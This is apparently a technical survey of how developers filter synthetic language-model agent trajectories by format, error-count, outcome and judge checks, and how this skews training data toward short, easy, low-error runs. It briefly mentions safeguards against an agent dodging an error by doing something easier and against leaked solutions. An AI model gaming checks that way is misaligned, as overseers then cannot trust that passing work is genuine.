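# Filtering synthetic agent trajectories by format and error checks, and the selection bias it causes

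## What agent trajectories are and how synthetic ones are made

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It writes a message, calls a tool such as a command line or a search engine, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or hits a limit. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last reply. Developers train new agents on trajectories. Most of these are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them, because people seldom write out hundreds of tool calls by hand.

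Models often fail, so developers generate many more trajectories than they use. They keep the ones that pass a set of checks, called the acceptance rule. The rule typically requires correctly structured output, few failed tool calls, and a successful outcome. The kept trajectories therefore overrepresent tasks that the generating model could already do and runs in which little went wrong, and the next model is trained on this skewed sample. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the data someone keeps and the population those data should represent.

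In an invented example, a developer gives an agent a small Python project and asks it to make a failing date test pass. The agent writes that it will run the tests and sends a request to do so. The shell returns one failure, for the date 29 February 2024. The agent then requests the source file but omits the request's closing brace, so nothing runs and it gets an error about invalid JSON (the text format in which many agents write their requests). It resends the request, correctly formatted, with the path `src/date.py`, but the shell returns an error because no such file exists. The agent then uses a single command to list the directory and print any file whose name starts with `date`. This finds `src/dates.py`, where the code assumes that February always has 28 days. The agent corrects the line and reruns the tests in one last command, and they pass.

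A turn is one agent message and the reply to it, so this record has five turns. A tool call is the structured request inside a message. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompt and the tools, parses the model's output and runs the calls it finds. The harness rejected the call with the missing brace, so that call never reached the shell. The call with the wrong path was well formed, and its error came from the environment, which here is the shell and the project files. Listing the directory and then opening the right file is a recovery. A filter that checks only the final tests would keep this trajectory, but one that rejects any trajectory with an error would discard it and lose an example of how to recover from a wrong path.

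### What training takes from a record

Write $x$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the agent's message in turn $t$ and $o_t$ for the environment's reply. A trajectory is then $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$. Laid end to end it forms a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of positions that the agent wrote. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

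$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}).$$

Each term is the negative log-probability the model assigns to one of the agent's tokens, given everything before it. The replies are included in $y_{<i}$, so the model conditions on them, but it is not trained to predict them. *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of trajectories instead of the number of tokens, which gives long trajectories more weight than short ones.

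The clearest reason to filter is that the sum weights all agent tokens equally, so each token in the request with the missing brace counts as much as each token in the edit that fixed the bug. Unless someone drops the record or masks those tokens, training makes the model more likely to leave off the brace in that situation.

Tool replies are left out of the training loss because the harness supplies them, so a deployed agent never has to write them. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to do mathematics with a code interpreter, masks the interpreter's output so that the model does not memorise it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in training models, warns that a model trained to predict tool output learns to invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. The loss keeps falling smoothly while this happens, so it does not reveal the problem.

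That warning looks too strong for at least one setting. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 50,000 trajectories of command-line work, in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's tokens, and another learned to predict the replies too. After SFT, the two versions scored about the same on single attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 4.5% against 4.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.2% against 7.9% for the 8-billion one. After reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the score, the smaller model that had learned replies led by 7.2% to 5.6%. The larger model that had learned replies trailed on single attempts but led by 27.0% to 23.6% when given sixteen tries at each task.

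It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing the environment better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, audited related methods by swapping the environment's true replies for mismatched ones. The share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose even when the training signal carried no information about the environment. Learning only from the agent's tokens remains standard, and the rest of the argument about filtering is based on it.

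### From STaR to agents

Researchers were training models on filtered model output before the present kind of agent existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write out its reasoning on arithmetic, common-sense questions and school mathematics. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round. They pointed out that this approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient is a sum of terms $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}=y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}, \hat{r} \mid x)$, where $\hat{r}$ is the reasoning and $\hat{y}$ the answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 0 when the answer is wrong, so failures add nothing to the gradient.

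The selection problem was there from the start, because a question that the model never answers correctly adds no training examples, and the rounds eventually stop producing new solutions. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, letting it reason towards that answer, and then deleting the hint from the training example.

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler, one-round version to school mathematics and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from an easy distribution and discarding some of them to imitate a difficult one. Statisticians set the acceptance probabilities so that the remaining samples follow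 a known target distribution exactly. Language model developers use the term more loosely, because they usually have no target distribution, only a test, and the samples that pass become the training distribution.

Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question, discarded those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Training on the remaining solutions raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled solutions from several models. The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), even though an average of 88.7 of its 100 solutions were correct, compared with 53.3 for the 7-billion model. Only 2.78 of its correct solutions were distinct, compared with 5.25 for the smaller model, so a high acceptance rate can accompany a poor training set.

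Two papers from October 2023 applied success filtering to agents. In one of them, *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions with a search tool in the ReAct format, which alternates a written thought, an action and an observation. They fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful trajectories, which raised Llama-2-7B from 14.8% to 26.2% exact matches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several lookups. They also tested GPT-3.5 with a search tool that returned a random result half the time. The fine-tuned model lost 5.1% of its score, and the prompted model lost 28.0%. They tentatively suggest that the successful trajectories already contained bad searches and GPT-4's successful reactions to them, which filtering by outcome does not remove.

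*AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered six kinds of task and in most cases kept only trajectories with a perfect final reward. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored higher when trained on the filtered set than on unfiltered data, with 1.96 against 1.34 on the kinds of task it had trained on and 0.65 against 0.47 on new kinds. The mix of tasks also changed a lot. Mind2Web, a set of website-navigation tasks, supplied 66% of the instructions but only 6.5% of the kept trajectories, even though its trajectories needed only two-thirds of full reward. The share from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 2.7% to 18%. A tight budget may explain some of this change, because it led Zeng and colleagues to use the weaker GPT-3.5 for part of Mind2Web.

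These papers and their models are now dated. Filtered SFT has since become a routine early stage of training, often a warm-up before RL, and the datasets have grown. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports 106 million unique documents and trajectories in its later training stages. It also relies on diversity and strong teachers, with "no verification in many pipelines", so filtering is common but not universal. Other developers reject smaller units than whole trajectories. *WEFT* (2026) splits a long task into sub-tasks, each with its own test. When the teacher fails one, the system restores the history and files to their state before that sub-task and retries only that part. This keeps the successful work, but the complete trajectory omits the failed attempts.

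### The generation pipeline

A pipeline begins with tasks, which developers take from existing collections or have a model write. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposes task ideas and then builds the files, the tool server and the test script. MiniMax-M2.5 then attempts each task, and Opus uses those attempts to revise the task so that it is clear and feasible. Some selection therefore happens before anyone filters a trajectory, because feasibility here depends partly on what MiniMax-M2.5 managed to do.

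Programming tasks usually run in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files that the agent can damage without consequences. Alternatively, a language model can simulate the tools by writing their replies. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) notes that real environments give authentic records but are expensive and require engineering effort, while simulated ones are cheap but prone to invented results. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses environments written as program code, which its developers consider more stable and easier to scale than live services or model-simulated tools.

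Then the teacher, the model that generates the trajectories, attempts the tasks. Developers often run it several times per task with some randomness in its output, so that one attempt may succeed where another fails. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists plain interaction of this sort as one of four approaches. The other three are rewriting or extending existing trajectories, searching a tree of possible actions, and having a model simulate the interaction.

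Trajectories can be hard to log accurately because some harnesses assemble a fresh prompt before every call, so the finished transcript doesn't match what the model read at each step. Orchard puts a proxy server between the harness and the model to record each input with its output. This turned 561 trajectories into 4,537 training pairs, about eight per trajectory. In ActICL, earlier reasoning reappears in later prompts, so Li and colleagues exclude the repeats from the loss to avoid training the model on the same tokens twice.

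Every run also needs a stopping point. Zeng and colleagues ended an attempt at a token limit and treated three identical outputs in a row as a failure. ActICL allows between 14 and 28 calls, with total budgets from about 98,000 to 393,000 tokens. Such limits also act as a filter, because a run that would have succeeded one call later counts as a failure.

The last steps are to score the finished runs, apply the acceptance rule and fine-tune on the accepted runs. The rule may have several stages. *Meta-Task* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, requires runs to pass all tests, then has a model review those that pass for leaked solutions and trivially short runs.

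### Whose attempts the model learns from

In teacher distillation, the model being trained (the student) learns from a stronger model (the teacher). *TRACE* (2026), a project on finding the causes of changes in business data, sampled attempts from Claude Opus 4.8 and kept only those whose final diagnosis matched the known answer, leaving 1,200 training trajectories. On difficult cases, it gave the teacher light hints to raise its success rate, a technique similar to the one in STaR.

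In the other arrangement, the teacher and student are the same model, which trains on its own accepted attempts. ActICL does this to train vision-language models to collect useful worked examples from a database before answering a question. Each model made four attempts at each of at least 20,000 task configurations, and Li and colleagues kept 4,000 attempts per model, at most two for any question. They kept an attempt only if every tool call was valid, resource use stayed within the limits and the answer was fully correct. They used the model's own attempts so that supervision would stay within behaviour the model can already reach.

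Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, add human experts and teams of cooperating agents as sources of trajectories. They sensibly point out that, of the two main sources, strong teacher models are expensive and pass on their biases, while models exploring on their own produce many poor trajectories and need effective filters.

Teacher-generated and self-generated trajectories also leave different gaps in coverage. A strong teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes how one early deviation takes the student into a situation that the teacher's successful demonstrations never covered, and more errors follow. Self-generated trajectories do contain the student's mistakes, but *JudgeMix* (2026) observes that a model that often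 fails gets little exposure to the states close to finishing a task.

Training a model on its own trajectories without a filter can make it worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on the model's own trajectories from 1,181 tasks. Its average over a group of benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205 with unfiltered data and rose to 0.421 with filtered data. On SWE-Bench, which consists of real bug reports from software projects, the filtered version scored 0.618 and the unfiltered one 0.090. This is a single comparison, and the filter mostly prevented harm, since the filtered version's benchmark average was only 0.016 above the original model's. Some developers still train without a filter. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) includes, for comparison, a method that trains a coding agent on all its own attempts, including failures.

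### Marathoner, a pipeline in numbers

In *Marathoner* (September 2026), Zhang, Ou and colleagues describe a distillation pipeline from end to end. They wanted a small model that could keep working on a programming task for hours. They started with 10,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and selected 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that added substantial new functions. Half of these pull requests added more than 1,000 lines of code.

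Each pull request becomes a task. The agent gets the project as it stood just before the change. The instruction is the pull request's opening comment or, failing that, the release notes or a description that a model writes from the change. The tests that came with the pull request check the new function, and the project's existing tests check that nothing else broke. The agent works in a bare Ubuntu container with internet access and has to install whatever the project needs.

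To generate trajectories, the team drew 50,000 of these tasks at random. They chained another 15,000 in groups of five to make 3,000 very long tasks, for a total of 53,000. The teacher was Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It worked through all the tasks in three harnesses (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw) so that the student would not become dependent on one. Time limits ran from 5 hours for the easiest tasks to 40 hours for the chained ones.

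The acceptance rule kept a trajectory only if every test passed, which for a chained task meant the tests of all five parts. This left 14,159 trajectories from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw, or 40,820 in all.

The acceptance rate is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts per task and harness. If there was one attempt each, there were 159,000 runs and 25.7% were accepted (26.7% in Claude Code, 25.6% in Codex and 24.7% in OpenClaw). Two attempts each would halve these figures, so 25.7% is best treated as a rough upper estimate. Even 159,000 runs are hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 32 at a time. At an average of one hour per run, they would take about 207 days, and the report on Kimi K3 dates only from July 2026. Either the limit applied to each machine or many runs ended quickly.

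The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter open model. Fine-tuning on the kept trajectories raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 27.3 to 49.7 and on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-Bench, from 43.8 to 58.4. RL then raised the scores to 57.2 and 77.5. The experiments that vary parts of the pipeline cover the chaining of tasks, the mix of harnesses and a bonus in the RL reward, but none includes a student trained on unfiltered Kimi K3 attempts, so how much the selection itself contributed is unknown.

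However many attempts were made per task, the 40,820 trajectories can cover at most 40,820 different tasks, so at least 12,180 of the 53,000 tasks, or 23%, have no trajectory in the training set. The true number is probably much higher, because Kimi K3 likely often solved the same task in more than one harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a second benefit of the filter, that a solved task must be sound. But the rule discards every unsolved task, whether it has broken tests or an impossible instruction or was only too hard for the teacher.

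## The acceptance rules and what they remove

Marathoner's acceptance rule had a single condition, that every test passed. Most developers also check how the agent worked, usually before they look at the result. A typical rule runs in this order:

```
accept(trajectory, task):
    failed_calls = 0
    for turn in trajectory:
        calls = parse(turn)
        if calls are malformed:                      reject "format"
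        for call in calls:
            if call.tool not in task.tools:          reject "unknown tool"
            if call.arguments violate the schema:    reject "arguments"
            if call.reply is an error:               failed_calls += 1
    if failed_calls > error_limit:                   reject "errors"
    if too short, too long or unfinished:            reject "length"
    if outcome_test(trajectory, task) fails:         reject "outcome"
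    if most of 3 judge verdicts are negative:        reject "judge"
    keep
```

A tool's schema lists the arguments it accepts and their types. The judge is another language model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. This rule is a composite, and most pipelines leave out at least one of its steps.

The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Parsing costs almost nothing, but *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of generating one trajectory at $0.30 and judging it three times at another $0.24. When every check runs on a finished trajectory, the order doesn't affect which trajectories survive, because each has to pass every check. It does affect the recorded reason for rejection, since a log usually shows only the first check that a trajectory failed.

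### Checks on single turns

A format check catches output that the harness cannot use, such as a request with a missing brace or a turn with no tool call. How often output fails the check depends partly on how unfamiliar the format is to the teacher. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) trained a research agent whose trajectories must follow four tagged stages (plan, research, review and answer), with every turn ending in either a tool call or an answer. Its teacher, Gemini-3.1-Pro, often broke these rules by leaving off closing tags, skipping required sections, inventing variants of tool names, or answering without searching.

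Some of these faults would have broken the harness. Answering from memory, however, is a fault only because the prompt forbids answering in the first turn, and the answer may well have been right. The ban makes sense for a research agent, since the student is supposed to learn to search, but a rejection for this reason is weak evidence of whether the teacher understood the question.

Li and colleagues removed the faulty trajectories after generation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *VSearcher*, where they train an agent to search the web to answer questions about images. During RL, they check the format at every step and end the run at the first failure. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a run that ends early presumably gets no reward, however good its searches were. But stopping early saves time, since a run can last up to 30 steps and two and a half hours.

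The same project has a much looser rule for its SFT data. Zhang and colleagues kept every Gemini-3-Pro trajectory whose final answer was correct, which gave them 1,308 trajectories.

Argument checks look inside a call that has parsed correctly. In *GameGo* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues trained agents to write browser games, and they rejected trajectories that named undefined tools, left out required arguments or passed parameters the tool does not declare. (They exempted calls to the text-search tool grep from the argument rules.) Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SimCRAFT*, went further for an agent that plans the analysis of satellite images. Processing real imagery would have cost too much, so they built a mock engine that only checks whether each call could work:

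- The schema check tests the types and ranges of the arguments.
- The dependency check keeps a register of files and refuses any call that refers to a path not in it.
- The compatibility check refuses physically impossible requests, such as a vegetation index that needs near-infrared light from a product without that band.

These checks catch invented file names and parameters, which would otherwise teach a student model to invent them too. They also catch harmless probing, such as when an agent that doesn't know where a file is sensibly tries the most likely path and learns from the error.

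Pipelines also differ on whether a bad argument is a fault in the data or a normal event in a run. Lee and colleagues treat it as a normal event. Their pipeline, SimSAT, uses a language model to simulate 65 invented apps. If a call lacks an argument, a program returns an error message and the run continues. But if the agent calls an app that was not used to write the task, the run ends at once. This rule stops agents that stray from the task, but it would also stop an agent that was asked to trim a shopping cart and opened the user's notes to look for a budget.

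If a developer stops a run early, they can't find out what the agent would have done next. Letting the run finish before rejecting it gives them the whole record, so they can apply a looser rule to it later.

### How many errors are too many

Error limits are meant to remove trajectories in which an agent keeps making errors without progress, such as by repeating the same broken command. They also remove trajectories that contain productive trial and error or failures the agent did not cause. The comparison also includes two more systems. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that analyses data by running blocks of Python called code cells. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one that writes a block of code to call several tools in a single turn.

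| Pipeline | What triggers rejection | When it applies | What happens to a recovered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSearcher, by Zhang and colleagues | The first format failure | During RL; stops the run | The agent gets no chance to recover from a format failure |
| RubricEM, by Li and colleagues | Reportedly, two or more tool errors in a row | After the run, for SFT | A single recovered error may stay |
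| VeriGraph, by Jin and colleagues | More than 50% of code cells fail | After the run, for SFT | A small fraction of such runs stays, on purpose |
| GameGo, by Yang and colleagues | Ten or more failed tool calls | After the run, for SFT | It may stay if the total is below ten |
| HyperTool, by Du and colleagues | A failure that repair did not resolve | Repair during the run, rejection after it, for SFT | It may stay if the repair worked |

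These limits are hard to rank by strictness because they use different units. Suppose each of an agent's calls has an independent 5% chance of failing. In a run of 30 calls, the chance of ten or more failures is about one in a million, and the chance of two in a row is about 7%. In a run of 200 calls, those chances rise to about 55% and 38%. More than half of the calls failing is practically impossible at either length. GameGo's limit is therefore very lenient for short runs and quite severe for long ones, while VeriGraph's depends on the failure rate and hardly at all on length. A developer can also skip the cutoff and rank runs by their share of failed calls, as rStar2-Agent does in RL.

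In HyperTool, Du and colleagues remove trajectories with failures that a repair step did not resolve. When a block of code fails, the system shows the model its code and the error and asks for a corrected version. A separate check confirms that the new code still has the same target and purpose, so the model cannot avoid the error by doing something easier. The system stops after a limited number of attempts.

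To limit unproductive repair, Yang and colleagues also reject a trajectory if errors from a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes without running it) lead to more than three rounds of repairs, or if the agent edits the same file in fourteen consecutive turns. The second limit probably removes some ordinary work, since most of a small game's code can be in one file. They also check for replies marked as successful that contain a broken connection or another transport failure. These replies would be confusing to train on, but the failures come from the network, not the agent.

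A project's acceptance rules can be stricter for RL than for SFT, or the reverse. VSearcher is stricter about format in RL. VeriGraph is more lenient in RL and counts a run as valid if the agent submitted an answer within the turn limit and at least one tool call succeeded. One reason to be lenient in RL is that the model can still learn from a bad run through its low reward, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate every agent token that survives filtering and masking.

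### One trajectory under different rules

The invented trajectory about the date bug shows how much these rules differ. It has two errors, the missing brace in turn 2 and the wrong path in turn 3, and its final tests pass.

VSearcher's RL rule would end this run in turn 2, before the agent found the bug, but its SFT filter would keep the run because the result is correct.

RubricEM's filter would discard the trajectory because its two errors are consecutive. Li and colleagues also remove trajectories that violate tool-call syntax, so the missing brace alone would disqualify it.

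VeriGraph's error limit would accept the run because only two of the five calls, or 40%, failed. But this depends on what counts as a failure. Test programs usually return an error code when a test fails, so a harness that relies on those codes would also count turn 1, in which the agent ran the tests and correctly learned that one was failing. The share would then be 60%, and the limit would reject the run because of a good first step. Even at 40%, the run would be eligible but might still be dropped, because Jin and colleagues keep only a small fraction of the runs with recovered mistakes.

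The trajectory with the missing brace is well below GameGo's limit of ten errors, but Yang and colleagues also check separately for truncated JSON arguments, which would probably catch it. A rule with a generous error limit can therefore still reject trajectories with few errors.

### Length, outcome and the judge

Length limits catch runs that loop without progress and runs too short to contain real work. Jin and colleagues discard trajectories under 256 tokens or over 32,000, and Yang and colleagues discard those with fewer than eight messages. Lower limits can also remove efficient solutions to easy tasks, and upper limits can remove slow but sound solutions to hard ones. A cap on steps or time stops the run, while a limit on tokens or messages may apply only after it ends.

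Termination checks test whether the agent finished properly. VeriGraph requires the agent to submit an answer. GameGo is less strict: if the last four agent turns include a build command, it must have succeeded, but a trajectory isn't rejected for lacking one. When the final build succeeds, Yang and colleagues remove everything the agent did afterwards, which saves runs whose only fault is that they went on too long.

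An outcome test can only run at the end of a trajectory. It catches wrong results, including those from runs with no visible error. It can also reject a right answer that has an unexpected form or disagrees with a faulty reference answer. Outcome tests vary widely in what they check. GameGo requires a project that runs, but doesn't filter on its scores for requirements and visual quality. A game that looks poor or misses requirements can therefore enter the training set if its development record is clean.

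Where no program can check the result, the judge has to decide whether the task succeeded. SimSAT's apps exist only as simulated replies, so there is no final database to inspect. Lee and colleagues have Gemini-3.1-Pro judge each finished trajectory three times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict were wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, so a 10% error rate would fall to 2.8%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the same model judging the same text is likely to repeat its mistakes.

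Human annotators graded 200 trajectories, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected. They disagreed with 8 of the acceptances and 2 of the rejections. If this sample is representative, about 1,080 of the 13,506 trajectories in the final dataset are flawed, while only about 100 of the 5,176 that the judge rejected were sound. The judge therefore errs mostly by accepting flawed trajectories. Because the annotators used the same grading criteria as the judge, the comparison shows that the judge applies the criteria well, but not that the criteria are right.

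A pipeline can let the teacher try again after a judge rejects its trajectory. In *EO-Gym* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues, who also work on satellite images, have GPT-5.1 audit each trajectory that reaches the right answer. If the intermediate analysis contradicts that answer, GPT-5.1 sends feedback to the teacher, which tries again, for up to three cycles in all. About 62% of some 15,000 questions eventually produced a valid trajectory. A final automatic review of the training set removed only 126 of 7,768 examples.

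### Why trajectories fail

Few projects publish how many trajectories each check removed, but Lee and colleagues do for two runs of SimSAT. The run in which the agent acts by writing Python began with 10,509 tasks and lost 4,244 trajectories. The run in which it makes one JSON tool call per step began with 15,220 tasks and lost 7,979 trajectories.

| Reason for discarding | Python | JSON |
|---|---|---|
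| The judge rejected a finished run | 1,755 (41.35%) | 3,421 (42.88%) |
| The simulator failed | 1,201 (28.30%) | 723 (9.06%) |
| The agent called an unexpected app | 936 (22.05%) | 1,650 (20.68%) |
| The service running the teacher failed | 350 (8.25%) | 130 (1.63%) |
| The agent reached the limit of 50 steps | 1 (0.02%) | 2,055 (25.76%) |
| Other | 1 (0.02%) | 0 |

Many of these rejections don't reflect the quality of the agent's decisions. Among the Python runs, failures of the simulator and of the teacher's service caused 36.5% of rejections. The service failures included rate limits and decoding errors. The simulator failed when it could not produce a reply that passed its own checks within the allowed number of retries. Only 3.93% of simulated calls needed a retry, but each run contains many calls, so simulator failures removed 11% of all Python runs.

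Part of the simulator's share does depend on the agent, because the simulator also times out when the agent makes too many calls in one step. Lee and colleagues do not count these timeouts separately. A loop that handles fifty items in one step is often good programming, so the filter may remove some of the more efficient runs.

The effect of the setup is even clearer with the step limit, which removed 1 Python run and 2,055 JSON runs, a quarter of all JSON losses, although the teacher and the limit were the same. Lee and colleagues explain that one Python step can contain a whole procedure with loops and conditions, while a JSON agent needs a step for every call and has to carry the intermediate values in its context. They think this also explains why the judge rejected 32.1% of finished JSON runs but only 21.9% of finished Python runs, since an agent that copies values over many turns is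 more likely to drop a condition or use an old number. The Python and JSON agents worked on different sets of generated tasks, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap in step-limit losses.

Discarding runs that hit infrastructure failures biases the dataset toward short runs. Even if faults occur at random across calls, a run with more calls is more likely to hit one. Developers can correct for this by rerunning a task after a server failure, but they need a log that separates server failures from bad decisions, because an acceptance rate alone does not distinguish them.

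SimSAT's filtering also shifted the mix of tasks toward those involving fewer apps. Single-app tasks rose from 57% of the pool to 74% of the surviving trajectories, while three-app tasks fell from 14% to 6%. A developer who checked only the difficulty labels would have missed this shift, because tasks labelled hard made up 37% of the pool and 38% of the surviving trajectories. A judge had already filtered the pool, approving only about a third of the generated tasks before any agent attempted them.

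GameGo's figures are less detailed, but they also show that failing to finish the task can be a minor cause of loss. Yang and colleagues submitted 67,564 requests for games, and 65,082 runs completed their main phase. Integrity and format checks then cut these to 55,060, so about 80% of losses came after the main phase. Some of the projects rejected by these checks may have been broken. Yang and colleagues do not say how many trajectories each check removed.

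SimCRAFT's three checks rejected 13.6% of 16,200 candidates, a much lower rate than SimSAT's, and left 14,003. The lower rate doesn't mean that its teacher was better, because when a call fails, another agent gets the error and revises the plan, so many mistakes never become rejections. The automatic checks test only whether the calls are permissible, not whether the workflow answers the question. Wang and colleagues left that to four experts, who examined 2,800 of the accepted trajectories and passed 2,787.

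They even add errors on purpose. With a small probability, the mock engine reports a recoverable problem, such as too much cloud cover, so that the trajectories include examples of an agent failing and correcting itself. Wang and colleagues also kept in the training set the 13 trajectories that the experts had flagged, as a low level of noise that their training method is meant to tolerate.

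## How filtering changes the distribution

Whatever checks an acceptance rule contains, its effect on the data follows from one formula. Write $p(\tau \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher, working in its environment, produces trajectory $\tau$ on task $x$. Let $A(\tau)$ be 1 if the rule accepts the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. The task's acceptance rate is the total probability of its accepted trajectories, and the kept trajectories follow the distribution $q$:

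$$Z(x) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x)\,A(\tau), \qquad q(\tau \mid x) = \frac{p(\tau \mid x)\,A(\tau)}{Z(x)}.$$

Filtering sets the probability of each rejected trajectory to zero and multiplies the probability of every accepted one by the same factor, $1/Z(x)$. If the teacher fixes a bug in one way three times as often as in another, and both fixes pass, the ratio in the kept data is still three to one.

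Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls $q$ the filtered model and proves that it is the closest distribution to the original among all those containing only accepted outputs. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. On accepted trajectories the ratio $q/p$ is always $1/Z(x)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau \mid x) \log \frac{q(\tau \mid x)}{p(\tau \mid x)} = -\log Z(x).$$

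The filtered distribution $q$ has $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = -\log Z(x)$, which is 0.69 nats for a task with a 50% acceptance rate and 4.61 nats for one with a 1% rate. Any other distribution $r$ over accepted trajectories diverges more from $p$, because $\mathrm{KL}(r\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(r\|q) - \log Z(x)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(r\|q)$ is positive.

Some rules are partly random, as when a judge's verdict varies between readings. The formula still holds if $A(\tau)$ is the probability of acceptance, so a run accepted 90% of the time gains nine times as much weight as one accepted 10% of the time. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that the distribution of accepted samples is the solution to a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the log of the acceptance probability and a KL penalty limits the change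 from the original distribution.

### The mix of tasks

Developers usually pool the accepted trajectories from all tasks. If task $x$ had a share $\rho(x)$ of the attempts, its share of the kept data is

$$q(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,Z(x)}{\bar Z}, \qquad \bar Z = \sum_x \rho(x)\,Z(x).$$

If two tasks have equal numbers of attempts and acceptance rates of 90% and 10%, they make up 90% and 10% of the filtered data. A task with an acceptance rate of $Z(x)=0$ is missing from the filtered data, and reweighting can't restore it because it has no accepted trajectories to weight.

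The total shift from filtering is $-\log \bar Z$, where $\bar Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. It is the sum of the shift between tasks, $\mathrm{KL}(q(x)\|\rho(x))$, and the average shift within them, so $\bar Z$ alone doesn't show how much the mix of tasks has changed. An overall rate of 50% could mean that the teacher passes every task half the time, which leaves the mix unchanged, or that it always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, which removes the others and changes nothing within the rest. A developer needs acceptance rates for each task to tell these cases apart.

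### Long and short attempts

Error limits favour short attempts even when the agent is equally careful in long ones. Suppose a teacher makes equal numbers of 10-turn and 40-turn attempts, and each turn has an independent 5% chance of an error. A zero-error rule accepts $0.95^{10} = 59.9\%$ of the short attempts and $0.95^{40} = 12.9\%$ of the long ones, so short attempts grow from 50% to 82% of the kept data. If the rule allows one error, an attempt of $T$ turns passes with probability

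$$0.95^{T} + T \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{T-1},$$

which is 91.4% for the short attempts and 39.9% for the long ones. Short attempts then make up 70% of the kept data.

SFT usually gives equal weight to each token rather than each attempt, so the share of turns matters too. Short attempts make up 20% of the turns before filtering, 54% after the zero-error rule, and 36% after the rule that allows one error.

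Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a tool will probably misuse it again. The table adds two clustered patterns with the same 5% average error rate. In the first, a turn right after an error has a 50% chance of failing too. In the second, one attempt in ten has a 50% error rate on every turn and the others have no errors.

| Pattern of errors | Rule | 10-turn attempts accepted | 40-turn attempts accepted | Short attempts among those kept |
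|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No errors | 59.9% | 12.9% | 82% |
| Independent | At most one error | 91.4% | 39.9% | 70% |
| Independent | Errors in at most 10% of turns | 91.4% | 95.2% | 49% |
| Errors follow errors | No errors | 74.7% | 33.6% | 69% |
| Errors follow errors | At most one error | 87.1% | 53.1% | 62% |
| A few bad attempts | No errors | 90.0% | 90.0% | 50% |

When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer attempts, so a zero-error rule accepts more attempts and the bias towards short ones shrinks. If the errors all fall in a few bad attempts, the bias vanishes. But clustering also means that allowing one error helps short attempts less, because a second error often follows the first.

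A limit on the share of failed turns, such as VeriGraph's, nearly removes this bias when errors are independent. The calculation assumes that long attempts have the same error rate as short ones. If long attempts come mostly from hard tasks, their error rate is probably higher and the bias stronger. Measurements on real datasets show that filtering does make hard tasks rarer.

### Which actions the data favour

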